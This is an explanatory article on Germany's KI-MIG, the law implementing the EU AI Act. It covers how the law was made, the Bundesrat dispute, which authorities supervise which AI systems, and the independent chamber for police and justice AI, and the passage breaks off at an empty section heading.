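# Germany's AI Act implementation law (KI-MIG) and the dispute over industrial AI

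## What the AI Act leaves to member states, and how Germany's law was made

The KI-MIG (*KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz*, or AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act) is the German law that implements the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common rules for AI systems across the EU. The KI-MIG sets out which German authorities enforce those rules, what powers and fines they can use, and how they support companies. It has been in force since 29 July 2026. While the bill was before parliament, the German government was also pressing the EU to take industrial AI out of the AI Act. That dispute ended in a compromise on machinery, which led to changes in the German bill shortly before its adoption.

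### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Robert Kilian of the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband told Germany's elected parliament, the Bundestag, that the Act was at its core a "horizontal" product safety regulation, meaning one that applies across all industries (Kilian 2024). Much of its vocabulary comes from the law on toys, lifts and machines, and its duties grow with the risk a system poses.

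Article 5 bans a few practices outright, such as building a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from surveillance footage. Other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to label it. A spam filter falls into none of these groups, and its maker has hardly any duties under the Act.

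Most of the AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems. Their providers, the firms that develop a system or market it under their own name, have to manage its risks, document how it works, use suitable training data and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers, who use a system professionally, have fewer duties. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product it is part of.

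Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and social benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. The Act exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category, such as those that only carry out a narrow preparatory task, provided they do not profile people.

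Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Annex I has two sections, and much of the German dispute is about the difference between them.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. These products include lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and cableways. Section B lists the laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, railways and ships' equipment, and the AI Act mostly does not apply directly to products under these laws. EU lawmakers instead amended the sectoral laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed technical rules under them. The AI Act's official title, which the German law repeats in full, is mostly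 a list of these amended laws.

If a manufacturer builds a camera system that decides whether a lift door may close, and the system meets the conditions for high risk, the manufacturer has to comply with both the lift rules and the AI Act. A car maker with a comparable system follows vehicle approval law, and meets the AI Act's requirements only in whatever form the Commission has written them into that law. Moving a product from Section A, which covers lifts, to Section B, which covers cars, therefore changes which rules the manufacturer follows and can change which authority carries out inspections. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, the EU regulation that amended the AI Act.

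This kind of inspection is called market surveillance. Under product safety law, before a product is sold, the manufacturer checks it against the requirements or pays a conformity assessment body to do so. A notifying authority authorises and monitors these bodies. After sale, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, test the product, and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it. Checks after sale matter more for AI, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems and no authority approves them beforehand.

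"Market surveillance" by the German authorities now covers somewhat more than the name suggests. The lead committee made clear in its report on the bill, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), that it also includes the bans, the transparency duties and a person's right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The authorities can therefore supervise an employer that uses a recruitment tool but does not sell one.

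### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a national law

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and citizens in every member state from the date it applies, unlike a directive, which national parliaments must first turn into domestic law. The European Commission (Europäische Kommission, 2025) describes the Act as fully harmonising the rules on marketing and using AI systems, which leaves national parliaments little room to tighten or loosen them. In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German government put the cost to business at zero, arguing that all the duties already follow from the regulation. The duties do come from the regulation, but the estimate gives little indication of what companies will spend on meeting them.

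The AI Act leaves the supervision of AI systems mainly to the member states, while the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie many applications. The member states must build the structures for supervision and enforcement themselves, as the law firm Heuking explains in *German Implementation Act for the AI Regulation (KI-MIG)* (2026). Germany needs a statute to do this, because officials need a legal basis to enter a company's premises or fine it, and someone has to decide which officials have those powers.

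The AI Act leaves three tasks to the states in particular.

Article 70 gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. One market surveillance authority must also act as the single point of contact for the Commission, other member states and the public. A state may choose a single regulator or divide the work among dozens, and Germany's choice caused most of the argument over the KI-MIG.

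Article 99 of the Act sets upper limits for the most serious fines, but member states must write the rules under which their authorities impose them, set penalties for breaches that have no fine in the Act, and decide whether public bodies can be fined.

Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. A sandbox is a supervised setting where a company can develop and test an AI system with an authority's guidance.

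Section 1 of the KI-MIG follows this division closely. It says the law covers the authorities under Article 70, measures to promote innovation, and fines under Article 99 (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The law has 20 sections, with the sandbox provision in section 13. Parliament passed it as part of a package that also amends three older laws. One amendment extends the Whistleblower Protection Act to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The other two adjust the rules on social data and on how BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, recovers its costs.

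### From the first draft to the Bundestag's vote

Germany began drafting its implementation law before the EU deadline but still missed it by almost a year. The previous government's economy and justice ministries wrote a first draft, BMWK and BMJ's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, which never became law. After the election of February 2025, the new government set up a digital ministry, the BMDS, and made it responsible for the law. BMDS's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) is dated 11 September 2025, nearly six weeks after the deadline, and already has the KI-MIG's present name.

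The ministry received 57 responses to its consultation and revised the draft. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the site ai-regulation.com, describes the bill as a development of the September text and reports that the government wanted to add no national requirements. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the government also wanted to avoid legal uncertainty for companies and authorities, as well as infringement proceedings, in which the Commission can take a member state to court for not carrying out EU law.

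The federal cabinet almost certainly adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, a Wednesday, which is the cabinet's usual meeting day. The digital industry association Bitkom issued a press release that day, *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), which reports that the cabinet had adopted the bill "today". The chamber of commerce's statement, DIHK's *Cabinet Decision on the EU AI Regulation* (2026), has the same date, and Gleiss Lutz also gives the 11th. A members' briefing, KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), gives 10 February instead.

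Two days later the government sent the bill, marked as especially urgent, to the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the governments of the 16 federal states (the Länder) vote on federal laws. The constitution allows the government to pass such a bill on to the Bundestag after three weeks without waiting for the Bundesrat's opinion, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz did so on 9 March. Unusually, the Bundestag therefore held its first reading on 20 March, a week before the Bundesrat (2026) adopted its opinion, which sought changes to the section on who supervises what. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) sent that opinion to parliament with its reply, dated 1 April.

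At the first reading, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger defended the bill for relying on existing authorities instead of creating a new AI super-authority, and for avoiding gold-plating, the practice of adding national requirements on top of EU law (Bundesregierung, 2026). Three days later the lead committee heard ten experts, including the heads of the Federal Network Agency (the telecoms and energy network regulator that was to become the default AI supervisor), the federal cybersecurity office and the federal data protection authority.

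The committee finished its work on 10 June. The governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), voted for the bill. The right-wing AfD and the Greens voted against it, for nearly opposite reasons, and the Left abstained.

The AfD objected to the size of the apparatus, citing 49 million euros of extra cost a year, 43 new posts at the Federal Network Agency, and responsibilities spread over six federal bodies and 16 Länder. These figures are consistent with the government's own estimates, although the 49 million covers the entire public administration. The federal share is just under 16 million. The Länder and municipalities carry the other 33 million, and the AfD also complained that the federal government refused to compensate the Länder.

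The Greens considered the supervision too weak, saying it lacked adequate resources, clear responsibilities, truly independent oversight and firm protection of fundamental rights. They also criticized the government for not presenting its bill until March 2026, although they had urged it to act in October 2025. Their own 21-point motion called for, among other things, a public register of AI used in the federal administration and an end to AI-based biometric identification in public places. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted it down.

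The Left supported the Greens' motion and welcomed the new structures as overdue, but doubted the legality of one of them, the special chamber that the KI-MIG creates for AI in sensitive areas such as policing. The chamber's members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency, and the Left thought this overlap probably falls short of the independence that the AI Act requires.

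On the government side, the CDU/CSU argued that the bill pools expertise in existing bodies and that supervision and innovation do not conflict. The SPD highlighted parliament's additions, above all an evaluation of the new structures after 18 months and a committee in which federal and Länder authorities can agree on how to interpret the rules. These amendments had wider support than the bill itself, since the Left voted for them and the Greens abstained. The opposition parties' positions on the bill also varied between committees. The Left voted against it in the labour committee, and the Greens only abstained in the culture committee.

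The Bundestag passed the law the next day, 11 June 2026. Some coverage, including ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), is dated 12 June because it was published the day after the vote.

### Whether the Bundesrat had to consent

The Bundestag (2026) sent the adopted text to the Bundesrat on 19 June. A week later, the Bundesrat's digital committee put the law briefly at some risk by recommending that the mediation committee, a joint body of the two chambers that negotiates compromises, be called to rewrite it fundamentally. The digital committee objected that the law left too much supervision to the Länder, according to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026). It feared a patchwork of state authorities with differing interpretations, duplicate structures, and competition for scarce specialists. Although the Bundesrat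 represents the Länder, its committee wanted the federation to take over market surveillance nationwide.

On 10 July, however, the full Bundesrat (2026) decided not to call the mediation committee. The government of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, one of the Länder, also opposed calling it, according to its voting record, *Abstimmungsverhalten des Landes Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (Landesregierung Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, 2026).

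The documents leave little doubt that the KI-MIG did not require the Bundesrat's consent (*Zustimmung*). Under German constitutional law, only certain federal laws require consent, and these fail unless a majority of the Bundesrat votes for them. With all others, the chamber can only call the mediation committee and afterwards lodge an objection, which the Bundestag can outvote. Some summaries nonetheless say that the Bundesrat consented to the KI-MIG. Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, for example, refers to the Bundesrat's *Zustimmung* and reports in the next sentence that the call for mediation failed.

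The clearest evidence that the KI-MIG did not need the Bundesrat's consent is its enacting formula. A law that needed consent opens by stating that the Bundestag adopted it with the consent of the Bundesrat. The KI-MIG's formula mentions only the Bundestag, and the gazette adds at the end that the Bundesrat's constitutional rights have been respected. On the agenda for 10 July, as shown in the voting list of the Hamburger Senat (2026), Hamburg's state government, the law appears under Article 77(2) of the constitution, the provision on mediation. In a list from an earlier session by the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg (2025), a law that needed consent appears under other articles and its entry ends with the words "consent to the law", while the entry for a law under Article 77(2) ends with the decision not to call the mediation committee. The Bundesrat also decided not to call the committee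 on the KI-MIG.

The Länder thus had no veto over the law, although the government estimates that they and their municipalities bear about two thirds of its yearly administrative cost. They could have delayed it through mediation in mid-July, which would very probably have run past 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application.

The federal president signed the law on 22 July, the gazette published it on 28 July, and it entered into force the next day. The Federal Network Agency took up its role immediately, as it announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026). The law took effect four days short of a year late. During that time the AI Act's bans already applied, but no German authority had a statutory mandate under the Act to enforce them. The high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July,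 has postponed them further.

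## Which authority supervises which AI system

Under section 2 of the KI-MIG, every AI system that the AI Act covers has a market surveillance authority. This is the Federal Network Agency unless the law names another body. The law names other bodies quite often, so a company has to check the exceptions before concluding that the Network Agency is its supervisor.

The authority responsible for an AI system enforces all of the AI Act's rules for it, including the bans and transparency duties. According to the explanatory memorandum to the government's bill, the authority can also check whether a provider was right to treat a system as not high-risk. If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, the same authority enforces that law. The European Commission's AI Office remains responsible for general-purpose AI models.

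### Finding the authority

The paragraphs of section 2 do not follow the order in which a company would need them. In most cases these questions, taken in turn, lead to the right authority:

1. Is a public body of a Land or a municipality marketing or using the system? If so, an authority that the Land designates is responsible.
2. Is a media company marketing or using it for journalism or advertising? Then the authority again depends on Land law, and in practice it is the state media authority.
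3. Is the system a product under one of the laws in Annex I, Section A, or a safety component of such a product? Then it goes to the authority that already inspects the product.
4. Is a financial firm marketing or using it in direct connection with a regulated financial activity? Then BaFin is responsible, or another financial supervisor if BaFin does not supervise the firm.
5. Is it a high-risk system for policing, border control, justice or democratic processes? Then it goes to the AI Market Surveillance Chamber within the Federal Network Agency.
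6. In all other cases the Federal Network Agency is responsible. If a federal tax authority is using the system to administer taxes, however, the agency needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can enforce anything.

For seven ordinary systems, the answers are as follows.

| AI system | Responsible authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer's recruitment tool | Federal Network Agency | Recruitment is an Annex III use, and no exception applies |
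| A bank's credit scoring | BaFin | The scoring directly serves lending, a regulated financial activity |
| The same bank's canteen chatbot | Federal Network Agency | The canteen has no direct connection with banking |
| An AI medical device | The Land authority that already inspects medical devices | Medical device law is in Annex I, Section A |
| A state school's grading software | The authority that the Land designates | The school is a public body of the Land or municipality |
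| A newspaper's tool for drafting articles | The state media authority | A media company uses it for journalism |
| A federal tax office's system for checking refund claims | Federal Network Agency, which needs the Finance Ministry's agreement to enforce | A federal tax authority uses it to administer taxes |

Which authority supervises an AI system often depends as much on who uses it as on the software. If a vendor sells the same recruitment tool to a bank, a newspaper and a city administration, the Federal Network Agency supervises its use by the bank and the newspaper, because hiring is neither a financial activity nor journalism. The authority that the city's Land designates supervises its use by the city.

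### AI in regulated products

Section 2(2) leaves the supervision of AI in products to the authorities that already inspect those products. For toys and medical devices, these are authorities of the Länder. Section A of the AI Act's Annex I listed twelve product laws when the bill reached the Bundesrat, but it no longer includes machinery. The government also expects the rule to cover future product laws of the same type, possibly including some on cars.

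The wording leaves some doubt about how much AI the product inspectors supervise. The statute, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, covers AI systems that are "connected with" a Section A product. The memorandum describes a narrower group, AI that is itself such a product or serves as a safety component in one. A voice assistant that chats with passengers in a lift is arguably connected with the lift but has nothing to do with its safety. The Federal Network Agency would supervise it under the memorandum's reading, while the statute's wording would also allow the lift inspectors to do so.

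### The "direct connection" test in finance

BaFin is responsible when the firm belongs to one of 25 listed categories, such as banks, insurers, payment institutions, crypto service providers and crowdfunding platforms, and the AI system is "in direct connection" with a regulated financial activity. Its responsibility includes large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, because the AI Act gives the ECB no market surveillance tasks.

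The memorandum's main examples, both from Annex III, are systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It says other systems may qualify but names none, so it is unclear whether AI for a bank's internal risk management or financial control, for example, would qualify.

In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat asked parliament to delete the word "direct" so that BaFin would supervise any AI connected with a regulated activity. It pointed out that recital 158, in the AI Act's introductory explanation, refers to existing rules on banks' governance and risk management when explaining why financial supervisors should have this role. It also noted that the rule for product authorities does not require the connection to be direct.

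The federal government refused, replying that BaFin would have to build up expertise far from its core task, for example in a bank's personnel management, and that the mere use of AI is no reason to move responsibilities that work well. It also relied on Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which itself refers to a direct connection with financial services.

That last argument supports the German wording but does not make it compulsory. The memorandum acknowledges that the bill goes beyond Article 74(6) in another respect, by extending BaFin's role to firms that it supervises under purely national law. If Germany could do that, it could probably also have extended the role to more of each firm's AI. The choice was based mainly on where BaFin has expertise.

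The Bundesrat was also concerned that banks, which use AI both inside and outside their regulated business, would constantly have to work out with supervisors which side a system falls on. It asked the government to consider putting BaFin in charge of all of a bank's AI. The government saw no duplication, because either BaFin or the Network Agency supervises each system. It said most cases are clear, with credit scoring going to BaFin and recruitment to the Network Agency, for example, and it expected to settle borderline cases quickly in practice. This is a fair answer for any single system, but the Bundesrat was concerned with the bank as a whole, which still has two AI supervisors.

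It is harder to tell which authority supervises bought-in software. Section 2(3) covers AI systems that a listed firm markets, puts into service or uses, so BaFin is responsible when a bank uses scoring software from an outside vendor. The wording is less clear on whether BaFin can also act against the vendor, which is not a financial firm. If an online shop uses the same software to decide who may pay by invoice, the Network Agency supervises the shop.

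Some financial institutions, such as small insurers supervised by a Land, are not under BaFin. Section 2(4) assigns their finance-related AI to the authority that already acts as their financial supervisor, either by law or by agreement with BaFin. In June, the Bundestag's lead committee added an exception for several groups of intermediaries with a trade licence, including insurance, investment and mortgage brokers, whose AI falls back to the Federal Network Agency. The exception probably spares the chambers of commerce and local trade offices that license brokers from having to supervise AI, but it also means that BaFin supervises an AI tool for assessing life insurance applicants when an insurer uses it, while the Network Agency supervises it when a broker does.

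### Public bodies of the Länder

The government leaves supervision of these bodies to the Länder for a constitutional reason. According to the memorandum, the Länder are states in their own right, so a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies. The rule also covers municipalities and the tax offices of the Länder. It takes priority over the Chamber's responsibility for sensitive areas, so an authority of the Land, not the Chamber, supervises a state police force.

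The Bundesrat said this field is far larger than that of the federal bodies that remain with the Network Agency. It tried three times to change or soften the rule.

The Bundesrat wanted a clause allowing the federal government and individual Länder to agree by treaty that a federal authority would handle enforcement. It pointed out that in December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had named the AI Act as a field in which to pool enforcement. The federal government promised to examine the idea, but the enacted law contains no such clause.

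The Bundesrat also asked for the rule to take effect a year later, so that the Länder could set up their authorities. The government rejected this because the default rule would have made the Network Agency responsible for the Länder in the meantime. The government thought the constitutional objection applied even if the arrangement lasted only twelve months.

The Bundesrat's remaining proposal concerned tax software. The Länder develop it jointly, with one Land writing a program and all the others using it. Under section 2(6), up to 16 authorities could assess the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority responsible for the tax office that developed the program should decide for everyone, as long as the others use it unchanged. Data protection law already has a similar rule for tax software. The government also promised to examine this proposal,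 but the enacted law again does not address it.

Private suppliers face a similar problem. In his statement for the Bundestag hearing, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) wrote that a vendor selling to schools, security authorities and municipal offices across the country may formally have only one supervisor. But if the Länder authorities set different requirements for the public bodies that use its system, the vendor has to satisfy all of them in practice. Kilian expected this to hurt small companies most, because they lack the means to deal with several jurisdictions at once.

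Municipal savings banks, the *Sparkassen*, seem to fit two rules. They are institutions under public law, which suggests supervision by the Land, but they are also banks on BaFin's list. Section 2 does not specify which rule prevails. BaFin is more likely to supervise their credit scoring systems, because it already supervises savings banks as banks and Article 74(6) of the AI Act assigns such systems to financial supervisors. The law is less clear about their recruitment tools.

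### Journalism and advertising

Section 2(8) applies when media companies use AI to produce, offer or distribute their services for journalistic or advertising purposes. The government wanted to protect press freedom by keeping this supervision with bodies independent of the state, and to spare media companies an additional regulator. The KI-MIG leaves the choice of authority to Land law. Bitkom (2025) described a planned treaty between the Länder that would make the state media authorities responsible for certain duties under the AI Act. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, is still supervised under its own federal statute.

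The system's actual use counts, not what else it could do. The memorandum's broad concept of journalism includes research, editing, publication and archiving, provided that the user does at least some editorial work on the material. A company's public relations are not journalism. A manufacturer that generates its own advertisements with AI remains under the Network Agency's supervision because it is not a media company.

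Many newsroom tools are general assistants that other kinds of offices also use. For these, the media authority supervises only the journalistic use, and the other rules determine which authority supervises the company that supplies the assistant. If a broadcaster builds its own tool for its journalists, the media authority apparently supervises the broadcaster as provider too. The memorandum refers here to paragraph 1, which would mean the Network Agency, but in context this is almost certainly a mistake for sentence 1 of the media rule.

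Kilian doubted that the state media authorities were ready. He wrote that they have long experience with broadcasting and online media but have so far built up little visible technical knowledge of AI, and that their resources differ widely between the Länder.

### Federal tax authorities

The Federal Network Agency is responsible for AI at federal authorities, but section 2(7) limits its powers over AI in tax administration. If the agency has reason to believe that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the Finance Ministry's agreement. It can set the ministry a reasonable deadline, and if the two have not agreed by then, responsibility for that case passes to the ministry.

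According to the memorandum, the limit applies only to enforcement, so the agency can still investigate without asking the ministry. The government based the rule on the special position of the federal tax administration in Article 108 of the constitution. It said the transfer was meant to prevent a breach from continuing while two authorities argue over the remedy.

The arrangement's weakness is that the ministry already directs these tax authorities. It can take over a case against its own subordinates by withholding its agreement until the deadline passes. According to the memorandum, the ministry must then act independently and impartially, as the AI Act requires of every market surveillance authority. The KI-MIG adds no separate body or procedure within the ministry to ensure this.

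In June the Bundestag's committee extended the arrangement to the VBL, the supplementary pension institution for public employees. BaFin supervises the VBL's high-risk AI systems that are directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The Network Agency needs the ministry's agreement before it takes enforcement action over the rest of the VBL's AI.

### Who enforces the bans

Each sectoral authority also enforces the AI Act's bans within its field. Because the bans apply in every sector, parliament could instead have had one authority enforce them all.

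The AI Act bans a talking toy that exploits a child's age to encourage dangerous behaviour if it is likely to cause significant harm. In Germany, the toy inspectors of the Länder would have to act against it. BaFin is responsible if a lender rates its customers by a banned form of social scoring. The Act also bans employers, in most cases, from using AI to read their employees' emotions. If a bank does this, the Network Agency is responsible, because managing staff is not a financial activity.

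The Bundesrat objected that Article 74(3) of the AI Act makes product authorities responsible only for high-risk AI systems and the products connected with them. An AI toy, for example, might not be high-risk, since that depends on whether toy law requires an outside body to check it. If it is not high-risk, EU law would not assign it to the toy inspectors, but the KI-MIG does. The Bundesrat argued that the Länder would need extra expertise to enforce the AI Act's bans, and it asked the government to consider giving this task to the Federal Network Agency everywhere.

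The government rejected this because it wanted each company to deal with one authority for bans, high-risk requirements and transparency within a sector. It cited the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, which also favour examining these questions together. It added that the task is limited, because product authorities deal only with AI in their own products. There is a practical case for this position, since an inspector examining a toy can hardly decide which requirements apply to its AI system without also asking whether the system is legal. However, the Länder still have to maintain expertise that an individual product authority may rarely use.

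### The attempt to centralise product AI

The Bundesrat's most far-reaching demand was to delete section 2(2) and have the Federal Network Agency supervise all AI in Section A products. Article 74(3) allows a member state to designate a different authority from the one that inspects the product, provided the two coordinate. The Bundesrat argued that the bill created duplicate structures at federal and Länder level, and that "one authority, one product" was the wrong principle for such a complex subject. It also wanted to limit costs for the Länder.

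The Bundesrat committees that prepared the opinion warned that the bill would split product AI among more than fifty authorities. They wrote that German manufacturers compete with suppliers outside Europe that will try to sell non-compliant products over the internet, and that manufacturers need a single strong authority to stop this. The Länder were not entirely united, since the finance committee recommended supporting market surveillance authorities at Länder level in principle. The warning and the recommendation both lapsed once the full chamber voted to delete section 2(2).

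The digital committee had prepared a compromise. The Network Agency would supervise AI in Section A products for twelve months after the law took effect, and then the product authorities would take over. The committee meant to use the year to work out a permanent solution, perhaps a treaty between the Länder of the kind that already exists in product safety. It considered the schedule ambitious but realistic. It also wanted to keep the Länder from setting up authorities that they might soon merge.

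This was only a fallback, and it also lapsed when the chamber adopted the full demand, so the government never had to answer it. The Bundesrat did adopt a parallel proposal for the Network Agency to act as notifying authority for these products for twelve months. The government replied that this did not fit the structure of the bill and that a temporary designation would not create legal certainty. It would very likely have said the same about market surveillance.

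The government responded to the main demand by describing its model as a hybrid, with the Network Agency at the centre and existing authorities supervising the fields they already know. Companies would keep their existing contacts, as many of the affected industries had asked. The government's main argument was that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine, medical device or toy that contains it, so one authority should assess both together. Where that authority lacks AI experts, the Coordination and Competence Centre at the Network Agency is supposed to help.

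### One supervisor or several

The Bundesrat and the federal government accused each other of creating duplicate structures, and both objections had merit. The Bundesrat was concerned that many authorities would have to learn the same new subject. The government wanted to keep manufacturers from having one inspector for a product and another for its software. A company that makes only medical devices is therefore better off under the KI-MIG than under a single AI authority, while a software company that sells to banks, schools and publishers is probably worse off.

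Kilian argued for both, depending on the field. He preferred the Federal Network Agency in general, because companies almost always use AI systems across Länder borders, and differences in practice between the Länder would distort competition. A federal agency with many digital tasks can also offer specialists better pay and more interesting work. But he found the assignment to BaFin convincing, because BaFin knows the firms and its rules on risk management have already given it practice in validating AI components in credit risk models. It would have to adapt that practice to the AI Act.

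This argument for sectoral expertise is strongest for authorities that have already examined AI, such as BaFin. It is weaker for those that know the product or industry but not the technology. Kilian makes this objection to the state media authorities. The government's claim that the risk cannot be separated from the product still holds for authorities without AI expertise, but they depend more on outside help.

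The government had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder. The memorandum rejects this mainly because the process could not have been finished within the EU deadline. That deadline had already passed seven months before the bill reached parliament, so the argument explains the choice better than it justifies it. The memorandum also rejects leaving all supervision to the Länder, because companies need the law to be applied uniformly.

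The chambers of commerce complained that the bill concentrated on responsibilities, new administrative structures and complaints procedures, and did too little to help companies develop AI (DIHK, 2026).

The Bundestag made three changes to section 2 in June: the exception for brokers, the rule on the VBL and a provision that lets the Länder name contact points for media AI. None of them met the Bundesrat's demands. The Bundestag nevertheless said in an accompanying resolution that Germany should continue to pursue a "one-stop shop" for AI supervision, within the limits of the federal system.

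## Who oversees AI used by police, border authorities and courts

Member states are fairly free to choose who supervises most AI systems. Article 74(8) of the AI Act narrows that choice for high-risk systems in law enforcement, in migration, asylum and border control, and in justice and democratic processes. Typical examples are programs that estimate how likely a suspect is to reoffend, help officials examine asylum applications or help judges research the law. The article also covers biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when they are used for these purposes.

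A member state can assign these systems to its data protection authorities. Otherwise it must designate another authority under the same conditions that Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680 set for data protection authorities. This directive governs how police and criminal justice authorities handle personal data. The four articles require a supervisor to act with complete independence and to have its own staff and its own public annual budget. Its members may not take instructions, so a government may not tell them not to investigate its own police. National law must set out the qualifications they need, particularly in data protection.

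### The Chamber at the Network Agency

Germany decided to designate another authority. Section 4 of the KI-MIG creates the AI Market Surveillance Chamber within the Federal Network Agency. The agency's president chairs the chamber, and its two vice-presidents are the other members. The chamber decides by simple majority, so the vice-presidents can outvote the president. The president also has a casting vote, which matters only if a member is absent or abstains.

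Under the statute in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the Chamber acts with complete independence, free from direct or indirect outside influence, and neither seeks nor accepts instructions. This wording comes almost unchanged from the directive. The Chamber has a support office but otherwise relies on the agency's staff and money. While working for the Chamber, agency employees answer only to its members.

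The federal government modelled the Chamber on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide regulatory cases. It made the Chamber responsible for whole proceedings, not just final decisions, so that the Chamber can open cases on its own initiative. But the Chamber cannot fine a federal authority, because the KI-MIG rules out fines against public bodies.

Ministers normally answer to parliament for the authorities they can instruct. Nobody can instruct the Chamber, so the KI-MIG requires it to report to the Bundestag every year instead. The first report, on 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. It will cover only five months, all before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, so it can hardly show how well the Chamber enforces them.

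The Chamber would probably also examine certain biometric systems before they come into use, as well as supervising them afterwards. The AI Act provides for an outside check of these systems, which a conformity assessment body normally carries out. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority carries out the check instead. The government's explanatory memorandum assigns this task to the Network Agency, but it would presumably fall to the Chamber, because the Chamber is the market surveillance authority for these systems.

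### What the Chamber may not review

The AI Act has particularly strict rules on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database). Article 5 bans police from doing this live in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing person. Even then, a court or an independent authority must authorise it. Article 26(10) generally requires authorisation when police search recorded footage for a suspect.

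Section 4(5) of the KI-MIG bars the Chamber from reviewing whether an order for such use, or the use itself, met these requirements in an individual case. Courts can already review individual cases, and the government wanted to avoid duplicate structures and contradictory decisions. In the government's example, police must keep records of searches in recorded footage, and the Chamber checks only whether the records exist, not whether the search was lawful.

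The Chamber can still examine the system itself, including its accuracy, training data and human oversight arrangements. It can act if a facial recognition system misidentifies members of one ethnic group far more often than others, while the courts deal with cases where a judge wrongly allows police to use the system against a suspect. This division makes sense for single cases, but courts usually see one order at a time, and section 4(5) apparently keeps the Chamber from acting on a pattern of unlawful orders, even if it notices one in the records.

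The AI Act also prohibits market surveillance from impairing the independence of courts that use AI or influencing their judicial work. The Chamber can therefore examine a federal court's legal research tool but cannot question a judgment that a judge wrote using the tool.

### How much is left to the Chamber

The Länder supervise their own public bodies and run most of Germany's police forces and courts, so the Chamber's remit is much smaller than the list of subjects in section 2(5) suggests.

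| Field | Supervised by the Chamber | Supervised by an authority of the Land |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Federal Police and Federal Criminal Police Office | The police forces of the 16 Länder |
| Borders and migration | Border checks by the Federal Police, asylum decisions by the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees | Local immigration offices, border policing that a Land has taken on |
| Justice | Federal courts and federal prosecutors | All other courts and prosecutors |
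| Democratic processes | Parties and private firms that use AI to influence how people vote | Public bodies of the Länder and municipalities |

The ministry's draft of September 2025 gave the Chamber a wider remit, with no exception for the Länder. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025), a response from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute on digital society, warned that the draft might be unconstitutional. It pointed out that most high-risk uses in Annex III fall in areas that the Länder usually administer, and that the Federal Constitutional Court treats the federal and Länder administrations as separate in principle. The cabinet's bill of February 2026 included the exception.

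The Chamber's responsibility is also limited to high-risk systems. If the Federal Police uses an ordinary office chatbot, the Network Agency supervises it as usual. The same probably applies to a police tool that is not classed as high-risk because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. A provider that classifies its system this way therefore also changes its supervisor, at least until an authority checks the classification.

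The Bundesrat's opinion on the bill described the Chamber as covering only federal bodies' use of AI. The Chamber's remit is probably somewhat wider, because private companies develop much of the software that police use. The exception for the Länder applies when a public body of a Land markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. A company that sells facial recognition software is not a public body, so the Chamber would probably supervise it as the provider, even if it sells only to state police forces.

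The memorandum leaves some doubt about the scope of the exception for Länder bodies, because it describes the exception as covering "AI systems" that they use. If that includes the provider's duties, a company that sells one product to 16 police forces could face 16 authorities with different views on the product's design. The statute's wording better fits a narrower reading, in which the exception does not cover the provider's duties.

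### The authorities of the Länder

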